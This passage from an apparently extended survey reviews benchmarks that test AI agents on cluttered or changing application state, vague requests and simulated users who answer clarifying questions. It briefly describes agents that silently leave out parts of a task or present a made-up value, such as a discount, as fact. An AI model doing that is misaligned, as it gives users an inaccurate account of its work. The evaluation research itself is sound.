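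The choice of state also changed the gap between agents. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with the full set of files and by 7.7 points with the experts' selections. Part of Opus's advantage was in searching, and the selected files removed much of the need to search. The ranking of the three agents stayed the same.

Each expert had selected materials separately for every task. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, because the pass rate changed by at least 1.2 points on every task, including the three of eight where the experts had picked the same materials. Even so, it seems reasonable for benchmark builders to follow Hua and Lian's recommendation to report how they selected the materials and, if they have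 the resources, test a second person's selection.

In the second study, Niu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in five harnesses on the DuMateBench tasks, first with the files from the original sessions and then with three levels of added distractors. These included backups, old versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and corrupted content. At the highest level, the team made distractors for every file in the workspace, up to ten files per task. The files needed for the task stayed unchanged.

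The average score, which combines fixed checks with a language model's judgement of quality, fell by 20.08 points in the Hermes harness, 18.53 in Claude Code, 10.45 in OpenCode, 9.49 in OpenClaw and 1.67 in DuMate. The model was the same throughout, so the harness strongly influenced how well the model handled clutter. DuMate's small drop needs independent confirmation, because DuMate is the authors' own product and the tasks came from its users' sessions.

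Added clutter can also make a task ambiguous. If two files give different values and nothing shows which is current, even a careful person would have to guess. A lower score is evidence of a weakness in the agent only if the state still contains enough information to choose correctly.

### State that changes during the run

In most of these benchmarks, the applications change only when the agent changes them, whereas real inboxes receive new messages while people work. *OSWorld 2.0* includes ten tasks in which the benchmark sends an email or a team-chat message during the run. In the expense-claim task, an email that arrives after the agent has started changes what the agent should do. An agent that read the inbox only at the start would submit a claim based on old information.

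Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each earned a partial score (the weighted share of a task's checks that a run passes) of about 45% to 46% on these ten tasks, compared with an average of about 49% over all 108 tasks. Ten tasks are too few to attribute the difference to the new messages, especially since these tasks are also difficult in other ways.

In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), the environment changes whether or not the agent acts. Some events are noise, and agents work under time constraints, so an agent that thinks for too long can miss the moment to act. Gaia2 has 800 tasks in 12 simulated applications and runs on Meta's open-source platform Agents Research Environments (ARE). Its checker examines the agent's write actions, the ones that change data. Li and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark, object that most of the tasks are everyday phone tasks in simplified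 environments.

Tools can also fail temporarily. In ComplexMCP, the seed that determines the starting state also controls tool failures, so testers can reproduce them. Among the models tested, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, 55.31%. Three human volunteers, who called the same tools by typing commands, averaged 93.61%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap with humans may be smaller for current ones.

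Li, Yang and colleagues describe two habits behind the failures. One is a "clean-slate" bias, in which agents assume that an application is empty or in its default state. In their example, an agent asked to buy something doesn't check the cart, which already holds a banana, and pays for both. The other is giving up after a recoverable error. GPT-5.1 did this often. It made only 2.55 valid tool calls per task, compared with 10.23 for Gemini 3 Flash, and succeeded on 19.14% of tasks. These explanations come from reading run records rather than from paired tests with full and empty carts or with working and failing tools, so they don't show how much either habit lowered scores.

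Switching on faults at fixed intervals is a fairness problem because slower agents face more faults per task. DuMateBench interrupts the agent's network connection in several ways, and every 45 seconds during a run it randomly selects which faults to switch on. The fastest combination of harness and model in the study averaged 275 seconds per task, enough for about six selections, while the slowest averaged 1,039 seconds, enough for about 23.

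### Timing a change to what the agent has seen

Timing matters even more when the data change. Suppose a booking portal lists an appointment at one clinic and the benchmark then moves it to another. If the move happens before the agent opens the page, the agent reads the new location. If it happens after the agent books, the agent cannot take it into account. Only a move between these two steps tests whether the agent notices that its information is out of date. A change set for the second minute or the twentieth step will happen before some agents read the page and after others have booked, so they will in effect take different tests.

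*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tied the change to the agent's own requests. The portal first sends the page with the old value and logs it. The next suitable request, such as opening the booking form, triggers the change, and a guard prevents it from happening twice. Because a page the server sent may never reach the model, the harness separately records what the model received, though neither record can show that the model took in the value.

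The team also tests each task before running a model on it. A scripted agent that follows a correct route must succeed, which shows that the task is still possible after the change. A scripted agent with the weakness under test must fail. The checker must accept sound records and reject deliberately damaged ones. The team excludes a task from the evaluation if any of these tests cannot run.

Their main experiment used 16 versions of the clinic task with Claude Opus 5. The appointment's location changed in every run, and the original page remained available. The only difference was what the agent saw when it was about to confirm the booking:

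- With no extra information, it succeeded in 0 of 16 runs.
- With a reminder to check and a link to the original page, it succeeded in 2 of 16. It followed the link only once.
- With the reminder, the link and the current location, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

The difference between the reminder alone and the displayed location remained statistically significant after correcting for all 12 tests in the paper. Showing the location also saved the agent some navigation, so the result reflects both seeing the new value and having less to do.

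The second experiment concerned insurance claims. The correct payment is

$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit}).$$

For example, with a claim of $900, a deductible of $100 and a limit of $700, the agent should approve $700. If the limit drops to $500 after the agent has read it, the right answer becomes $500. Claude Opus 5 looked up the policy again every time and got all ten claims right without help. Claude Sonnet 5 got one out of ten right, and nine out of ten when the approval page displayed the current policy. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from none to five. Sonnet's improvement was significant in its preregistered test, but not after correcting for all 12 tests. Gemini's was not significant even before the correction.

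Opus 5 therefore checked for changes in one workflow and almost never in the other. The wording of the requests may partly explain this, since the insurance request mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic request had no similar hint. The score of 0 out of 16 also may not show poor work, because nobody had told the agent that appointments could move, and a human assistant who had just read the location might not look again either. Because the data changed in all the conditions compared, the experiments measure how the display affected success, not how much harm the change itself did.

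While developing EnvOS, Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own procedure. Seven had already affected runs used to judge a model. In one early set of 12 runs, the change never happened in three, because the trigger depended on the agent going back to a page. An agent that booked correctly in one of those three would have appeared to recover from the change. In another case, the model's provider replied that the account had reached its usage limit, and the software scored this reply as a failure by the model. A third defect placed the change one request too early in the log, so valid runs looked as if the agent had never seen the old value.

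Some of these defects appeared only when real models ran the tasks, because no scripted agent behaved in a way that exposed them. Testing a task in advance is therefore not enough, and a benchmark with mid-task changes also needs a log of every run showing when the agent received the old value, when the data changed and when the agent acted. Its builders should report how many runs they excluded because the change came at the wrong time or not at all.

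Such logs can still mislead. To test the finished system, Kadu and colleagues gave another AI agent the rules and some archived runs, and had it create damaged records. The system accepted 12 of 39 damaged records as sound and rejected 3 of 16 records that were meant to be valid, although the team disputes 19 of the expected answers.

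## Requests that leave information out

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent, "Send Mrs Novak her overdue invoice with the discount we agreed." This request leaves several things out. Mrs Novak's email address is in the customer database, so the agent can look it up. If nobody wrote the discount down, only the owner knows how large it is. The agent can choose the wording of the email, since many different messages would do.

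A fair checker has to treat these gaps differently:

- When the applications hold the missing information, the checker can insist on the right answer, provided the state points to only one. An agent that guesses the address instead of looking it up deserves to fail.
- When only the user has the information, the checker can insist on the right answer only if the agent had a way to ask. Otherwise passing depends on luck, and the checker should give credit to an agent that stops and reports the gap.
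- When the request has several acceptable readings, the checker has to accept all of them. The alternative is to reword the request until only one reading remains.

Looking something up and asking for it are different skills, so a benchmark that mixes them gives a score that is hard to interpret. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile phones, separates them by marking whether the agent can infer each missing detail from the user's history or must ask for it. The best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details that required asking.

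*AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes five ways an agent can respond to missing information: asking and waiting, working while asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, treating an assumption as fact, and silently leaving out the part of the task that depends on the missing information. If an agent makes up a 10% discount, the invoice in the system is the same whether or not the agent tells the owner the discount was made up. A checker that examines only the applications will give both runs the same result, although the owner would much prefer to be told.

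### Toolathlon's vague requests

Li and colleagues wrote Toolathlon's requests to resemble real users' requests, which are often short and vague. They required that the applications still contain enough information, such as existing records or a template, to determine what the user wants.

In the Notion recruitment task, the user asks the agent to update the candidate records on an HR page from the CVs in a folder, and to delete the sample entries. The agent must also send a rejection email to anyone who applied for a job that isn't open. The request includes the full text of the email, but not the format of the records or where to find the open jobs.

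The HR page has three databases: job positions, an application timeline and candidates. The job positions database gives a head count for each position, and a head count of zero means the job is closed. The candidates database contains sample rows that show what a record looks like. The request tells the agent to delete these rows, so it needs to read them first. In the successful run that Li and colleagues published, Claude Sonnet 4 read the job positions and candidates databases before it changed anything. It then entered ten candidates and sent four rejections, three to applicants for a securities trader job and one to an applicant for a portfolio manager job.

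Claude still had to use some judgement because Alice Jackson's CV lists two universities and the table has only one column for a school. It entered Columbia Business School, where she earned her master's degree. The table's column for the highest degree supports that choice.

Another task asks the agent to audit the security of a Kubernetes cluster and enter the results in a Google Sheet. The request mentions only the Week3 sheet, so the agent has to open the Week1 and Week2 sheets to learn the format. In a third task, the user wants a personal web page updated after some emails about accepted papers. The agent has to find the right GitHub repository and work out which files to edit.

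Since Toolathlon instructs the agent not to ask the user questions, these tasks are fair only if the starting state determines what the user wants. Five or six of the more experienced authors reviewed every task for correctness, solvability and ambiguity. A more direct test would be to give the request and the starting state to two careful people who had never seen the checker, and see whether they produced the same records.

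The model-publishing task, in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed to upload some images, is a borderline case. The request was for the best model's folder and a completed description page, but the images were elsewhere in the workspace. Li and colleagues argue that the agent should have seen from the description page that the images were needed. This seems fair, since a page with broken images is visibly unfinished, but a person who followed the request literally could have made the same mistake.

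A common way to fail this kind of task is to change data before looking for the missing information. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failed runs by GPT-5 mini in AppWorld and in a text simulation of household chores, and found that the agent often never looked for the information it needed. In one run, a user asked it to delete a payment card across several applications. The agent deleted the card in one and assumed that no other application had stored it.

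### Detailed instructions in MCPMark

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its 127 tasks cover Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser, and the average instruction is 288.6 words long. One browser task asks the agent to log in to a page with a Cloudflare test meant to block automated visitors. The instruction has eight numbered steps, including opening the page, typing the username, clicking the "Sign In" button and reporting the success message, followed by four notes on how the page behaves.

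Li and colleagues call such prompts overly detailed, because a step-by-step plan leaves the agent with less planning to do. Of the 14 other benchmarks in their comparison, they credit only Gaia2 with realistic vague requests. Wu and colleagues partly concede the point by proposing to add tasks with ambiguous intent in future work. While writing their tasks, they also sometimes removed unnecessary instructions to make a task harder. But when an agent fails a task with detailed instructions, it is less likely to have failed because it misunderstood the request.

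MCPMark was still difficult despite its detailed requests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 28.2% of its runs on MCPMark and 29.9% on Toolathlon. GPT-5 did much better on MCPMark, with 52.6% at medium reasoning effort compared with 30.6% on Toolathlon. The benchmarks also differ in their applications, starting states and checkers, so these figures can't show how much vagueness lowers a score. Measuring that would require testing agents on short and detailed versions of the same request.

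### How LHAW removes information

*LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows; Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison, mainly for information that the agent would have to get from the user. The team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI developers. They removed details from complete requests in existing benchmarks and measured how often agents still succeeded with and without a simulated user to ask. The requests came from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software projects.

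Pu and colleagues studied how agents failed on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany and arrived at four kinds of information that a request can lack:

- The goal is what to produce and what counts as finished. "Write the summary" doesn't identify the summary, its readers or its length.
- A constraint is a rule, threshold or method. "List top customers" leaves open whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders.
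- An input is a data source, file or tool. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't specify which dataset or where it is.
- Context is background knowledge, such as jargon or company practice. "Send the report to the team" assumes that the agent knows which team, and whether to use email or chat.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first splits each request into segments, such as a file name or a date range, and assigns each segment to one of these kinds. It then estimates two scores, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value without help. Together they give a priority for removal:

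$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

A required name for the output file has a priority of 1, because the wrong name fails the task and the agent can't guess the right one. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a guessability of 0.5 and a priority of 0.5. The method therefore doesn't completely exclude information that the applications hold.

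The model can delete a segment or replace it with vague words or a generic phrase. One original request is for sky-blue header cells (#87CEEB) and horizontally centred values in a spreadsheet. The colour becomes "a specific shade of blue" in the vague version and "an appropriate color" in the generic one. With details deleted, the request is only to change the header colour and "make sure all cell values are in their cells". Few users would write that last instruction, so it might alert an agent that something is missing.

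The published benchmark uses only deletion, removing one or two segments per request. In a comparison of the three methods on tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash solved, in at least one of three runs, 29.6% of the requests with deletions, 27.5% of those with generic phrases and 19.2% of those with vague words. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion is easier to notice.

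An agent can sometimes infer information that has been removed from a request. Another original request asks the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and to enter them in a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The shortened version omits the calculation, but it can still be inferred from the column heading. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on each variant (a request with information removed) to see whether the removal mattered.

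For each run, they recorded the terminal state, meaning the list of checks that it passed and failed. Let $c$ be the number of successful runs and $|S|$ the number of different terminal states. The variant then belongs to one of four classes:

- Outcome-critical ($c = 0$): the agent fails every time.
- Divergent ($c > 0$, $|S| > 1$): the agent succeeds at least once, but its runs end differently.
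- Benign ($c > 0$, $|S| = 1$): the agent succeeds every time, so it evidently didn't need the missing words.
- New task ($c = 0$, $|S| = 1$): every run fails the original checks in the same way, but the agent has correctly done what the shortened request asks.

The new-task class covers removals that leave a complete but different request. Without the age limits, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a clear request for all users. These variants also meet the definition of outcome-critical, so Pu and colleagues use a language model to tell the two classes apart based on the agent's answers. They then discard the new tasks.

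### Results with and without questions

The final benchmark has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 85 from TheAgentCompany and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro. Pu and colleagues tested four models on all three sets and Claude Opus 4.5 on only MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany, with three runs per variant. The main measure is pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of three runs. On MCP-Atlas, a run succeeds if it meets at least 75% of the task's checks.

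| MCP-Atlas, pass@3 | Complete request | Information removed | Removed, but the agent may ask | Runs with a question | Questions per run that had any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 |

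Every model lost about half of its successes when information was missing. Each regained a large part of them by asking for it, but none matched its score on the complete requests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points by asking, but GPT-5.2 asked far more questions. It gained 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet.

Success depended heavily on which kind of information was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved between 37% and 42% of the variants that lacked a goal, constraint or input, but 92% of those that lacked context. The other models scored from 75% to 92% on the variants that lacked context. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 12 of these variants, so each one changes a score by about eight points.

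Removing a second segment lowered Opus's score from 60.5% to 38.7%. When it could ask questions, Opus scored 73.7% with one segment missing and 80.6% with two. The score may have been higher with two missing because the user had more to tell the agent, and because the two groups contain different tasks.

TheAgentCompany's tasks were harder even with complete requests. The models solved 54% to 69% of the 13 selected tasks when requests were complete and 29% to 34% when they left information out. Asking questions added only 4 to 7 percentage points, probably because the rest of the work was also difficult.

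On SWE-Bench Pro, the four models tested scored 87% to 96% with complete requests and 69% to 79% with information removed. When it could ask questions, GPT-5.2 scored 91%, compared with 88% with complete requests. The other three models seldom asked, and having the option changed their scores by −1 to +4 points. Sonnet asked in 11% of its runs on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 79% on TheAgentCompany.

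| Runs with a question | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 12% |

Agents that could ask the user questions also received a warning in the system prompt that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would check for exact answers. Their gains may therefore come from the warning as well as from the user's answers.

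How often agents asked questions also depended on how the user was described. In an experiment on MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer questions, or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions when the user was described as waiting, and its partial score rose by 25.6 points. When the user was described as busy, it asked 124 and its score rose by 16.7 points.

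The agents' questions were often poor. A language model reviewed the runs, and its most common criticism was that the agent had packed several questions into one. By its ratings, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked too few questions in 26% of all runs and 48% of failed runs. Changing the prompting strategy helped little. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 with questions allowed scored between 37% and 40% under all four strategies tested, including one that made it write a plan first.

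More recent models still rarely ask clarifying questions in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked one in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated.

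### What the drop means

Pu and colleagues chose LHAW's tasks and its mix of variants, and both choices affect the size of the drop. The results therefore don't show that Claude Opus 4.5 fails about half of ordinary vague requests.

They used only MCP-Atlas tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three runs with the complete request. This filter is sensible, because a model's failure without the details shows little if it couldn't do the task with them. But it also guarantees these three models a starting score of 100% on the runs used to select the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used to select tasks, started at 87% and 93%. The first three models would probably also score a little below 100% on new runs.

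The 222 tasks that passed the filter produced 666 variants. From these, Pu and colleagues picked 100 to get 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign variants. The overall score is the average of the scores on the three classes, weighted by their shares. For Opus without questions, this gives

$$0.5 \times 14\% + 0.3 \times 73\% + 0.2 \times 90\% \approx 47\%.$$

If the mix had been 20 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 50 benign, the same agent would have scored about 70%, a drop of 30 points instead of 53. If allowed to ask questions, it would have scored about 87% instead of 78%.

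Deleting details from tasks in TheAgentCompany produced 233 candidate variants, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Excluding the new tasks, 68% were outcome-critical, a share that Pu and colleagues reduced to 47% when choosing the final set. Neither percentage measures how often real requests have such gaps, because the method targets details whose removal will do damage. Estimating that frequency would require a sample of real requests.

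The classes are uncertain because they are based on only a few runs. If an agent has a 20% chance of guessing a missing detail correctly in each run, it will fail all three runs with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. About half of such variants would therefore count as outcome-critical even though the agent sometimes succeeds. On TheAgentCompany, the models solved only 45% to 63% of the outcome-critical tasks even with the complete request, so many of the failures may have had other causes.

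GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants on SWE-Bench Pro and all 69 of the others when it could not ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same outcome-critical variants without asking. GPT-5.2's results are what would be expected if its own runs had determined which variants were classed as outcome-critical. Its score of 69% would then reflect only the mix of variants that Pu and colleagues chose. Its gain of 22 points from asking may also be too high, since some variants that it had failed three times by bad luck would have been solved in three new runs without any questions.

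Pass@3 has the opposite effect because it gives the agent three chances to guess. If a missing detail has three equally likely values, the agent has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly in a single run, but a chance of $1 - (2/3)^3$, or about 70%, of doing so at least once in three runs. A user who gives an agent a job once doesn't get this advantage, so the loss in ordinary use could be larger than LHAW's scores suggest for the same requests.

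Despite these problems, the comparison is good evidence that the removed details mattered and that agents could use the answers. On the outcome-critical variants from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 14% to 70% when it could ask questions. Small differences between models are less reliable. Pu and colleagues report Gemini 3 Pro's score with questions on this subset as 52% in one table and 62% in another.

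A benchmark can also determine whether a missing fact matters without running an agent. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which agents help a person make a plan that depends partly on facts only that person knows. A solver calculates how much each hidden fact could change the best plan. The benchmark also includes hidden facts that don't affect the plan, so it can detect needless questions. The solver's calculation is a firmer basis for judging a question than three runs of an agent, but it only works for problems a solver can handle, which excludes much office work.

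### Realism or defect

Benchmark builders disagree about whether a vague request is a strength or a fault. Li and colleagues present vagueness as part of Toolathlon's realism. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists underspecified requirements as a task fault. Their tool, BenchGuard, uses language models to compare a task's request, reference solution, checker and environment and find inconsistencies. It treats a request as faulty if the request lacks essential information and so has no unique solution.

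The two positions are closer than they seem. BenchGuard instructs its auditing model to ignore missing details that an agent can discover while working, such as file and column names, but to count an unstated method or threshold as a fault if the agent can't discover it. By this rule, the missing format of the "Week3" sheet is acceptable because the earlier sheets show it. The missing header colour in LHAW's spreadsheet would be a fault in a benchmark where the agent had nobody to ask.

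Task writers may misjudge what an agent can work out, because they usually know the intended answer and may not notice how much of it is missing from the request. Tu and colleagues found several examples in BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. One task is to find the correlation between gene length and average expression in protein-coding genes, but the reference solution also filters the genes by expression, which the request doesn't mention. In another task, the reference solution drops two samples without explanation. All five auditing models identified the dropped samples, but the experts who had reviewed the benchmark did not mark them as a problem.

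Requests in BIXBench often seem to leave out information. Experts revised 17 of 50 tasks and corrected 24 problems, 21 of which involved missing or ambiguous information in the request. The proportion may be lower for office work, because BIXBench's tasks are scientific and their answers often depend on the choice of statistical method. But anyone who writes a vague request together with its checker, as was done for Toolathlon, could overlook missing information in the same way.

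When several answers are acceptable, a request doesn't need more detail if the checker accepts all of them. In one of the BIXBench revisions, the experts specified that the agent should report a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the language model judging the answers already accepted both. A request that contradicts its checker does need rewriting. One task in Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, specified a PostgreSQL query while its tests required Spark SQL, and the team rewrote the task to use PostgreSQL throughout.

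Vague requests are worth including in a benchmark because people in offices do forget details and assume that a colleague will look things up. But the benchmark's builders should be able to show where the agent could have found each missing detail. The agent could find the details for "Week3" in the two earlier sheets, and those for Mrs Novak's discount by asking the owner. Pu and colleagues publish something similar for each LHAW variant: the text they removed, the questions the agent should ask and the original request.

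## Simulated users and the decision to ask

An agent can ask about Mrs Novak's discount only if the benchmark provides a user who can answer. Paying people to answer questions in thousands of runs would be expensive, and their answers would vary between runs. Most benchmarks that allow questions therefore use a simulated user. Its builders decide what information it has, when it sends messages and how it responds to questions it can't answer. Each of these choices can change the agent's success rate.

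### What the simulated user knows and says

In ThinkingBox, described by Li and colleagues, the software sends the opening request word for word in every run. The simulated user bases its later replies on a private brief of the remaining facts and a few rules of conduct. In one retail task, the brief contains the customer's name, email address and reason for wanting a membership upgrade.

After the opening, the simulated user speaks only in reply to the agent. Its instructions are to answer only what the agent asked and to copy names, numbers and dates exactly from the brief or the conversation. If it knows only some of the requested items, it gives those and asks about the rest. If it knows none, it replies "I don't know". It refuses to do the agent's work, such as drafting a text. It has no tools and sees only the messages, so it can't look anything up in the applications. The run stops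 after ten of its replies.

The simulated user has a smaller role in *OSWorld 2.0*. The agent works alone unless it decides to ask a question, which it should do when evidence is missing or contradictory and it can't resolve the problem using what is on the computer. The simulated user then answers from a limited set of facts written for that task. In one task, the agent prepares an application for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors to the United States need. After nine questionnaires, it should notice that the financial certificate shows $12,000 while the programme costs $18,000, then stop and ask for a new certificate. The new one has suspicious metadata, which the agent should also raise. Weaker agents submitted the application without the evidence.

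ThinkingBox mainly tests whether an agent can draw out facts in an ordinary service conversation, while these *OSWorld 2.0* tasks test whether it notices that it needs to start one. Only six of the 108 tasks are labeled with this difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% on them and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to rank the two.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) replaced free conversation with a language model that compares each question with a list of gaps that annotators planted in the task. If the question targets one of these gaps, the agent receives a stored answer. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". This makes questions easy to count, but the exchange is less like talking to a person.

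An invented example shows how such rules separate a good question from a vague one. Mrs Novak's invoice is for €500 of goods and €40 of delivery, and the owner's brief gives a 12% discount on the goods only. One agent asks, "Could you tell me more about the invoice?" The owner answers that it is the overdue one for Mrs Novak, which the agent already knew. The agent assumes 10% off everything, sends a bill for €486 and fails. Another agent asks, "What discount did you agree with her, and does it cover delivery?" The owner replies, "12%, on the goods only." This agent sends a bill for €480 and passes.

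HiL-Bench would be stricter with the second agent because it matches each question to at most one gap. If the percentage and the delivery rule were separate gaps, the agent would learn only one of them and have to ask again for the other.

### How long an answer stays useful

The owner's answer is worth much less once the invoice has gone out. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a run. They start from a simple model in which the agent commits itself further with every action that depends on the missing detail:

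$$\mathrm{VOI}_d(t) \le \mathrm{VOI}_d(0)\,(1 - C_d(t)).$$

Here $\mathrm{VOI}_d(t)$ is the gain from receiving a detail of kind $d$ at time $t$, and $C_d(t)$ is the share of the actions so far that depended on it. A missing goal affects nearly every step, so the value of learning it should fall quickly. A missing input affects only the steps that use it. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work. This is too pessimistic for many office tasks, where an agent can often correct a record or rewrite a file.

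The experiment used 84 of LHAW's shortened requests, with the agent's ability to ask switched off. Instead, the software sent the missing detail as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model had needed with the complete request. In two further conditions, the agent either had the complete request from the start or never received the detail. Three or four models ran each condition three times, for over 6,000 runs. The table gives the percentage of cases solved at least once in three runs, where a case is one request attempted by one model.

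| Missing information | Complete request | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

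On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal a tenth of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but learning it 70% of the way through no longer helped. The value of the information declined much more slowly on SWE-Bench Pro, perhaps partly because some of its tasks took a single action, so all five injection points fell at the same moment. The results from TheAgentCompany show little about the effect of timing, since agents solved at most 29% of any group of tasks even with complete requests.

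Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. On MCP-Atlas, the difference for missing goals is one percentage point, and the eight-point loss for missing inputs supplied 90% of the way through is about two cases out of 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, constraints and inputs all beat no answer.

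In a separate test, three models could decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The MCP-Atlas results suggest that questions about the goal came far too late. On TheAgentCompany, however, receiving the goal made no reliable difference at any point, so the delay may have done little harm.

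### Counting needless and missed questions

An agent often has to look around before it can tell what is missing, so asking everything at the outset isn't a solution either. Trinh and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks. With full access to the database and its documentation, the model asked about 61% of the planted gaps, compared with 11% when it had only the request.

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro and half database questions from the older benchmark BIRD. Annotators planted three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task. A blocker can be a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction. One request, for example, is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of quick. The agent must be unable to find or guess the answer, so a missing value can't be a common default such as port 8080. The team kept a task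 only if reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model came close to 90% when it had all the answers.

The main measure combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it resolves. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

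An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that asks a single question, resolving one blocker and missing the other four, scores 33%.

| | Solved with all answers given | Solved when free to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
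| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

A task again counts as solved if the model completes it in at least one of three runs. GPT-5.4 failed mostly because it didn't ask questions. On the database tasks, Gemini found about as many blockers as Claude but asked 6.6 questions per task, while Claude asked 4.5. Among the ten models on the fuller leaderboard, GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%.

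The fall from 91% to 39% overstates how poorly Claude asked questions, because a single unresolved blocker fails the task. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39%. The drop would have been much smaller if each task had only one blocker.

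Ask-F1 also doesn't replace the success rate, since on the software tasks Gemini had the higher Ask-F1 but Claude solved more tasks. The judge that sorts the questions makes mistakes. It recognised 91% of the questions that humans had labelled relevant, so about one relevant question in eleven got the reply "irrelevant question". Such an error lowers Ask-F1 and can make the agent fail the task, because the agent may conclude that the missing information doesn't matter.

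### The simulated user as a measuring instrument

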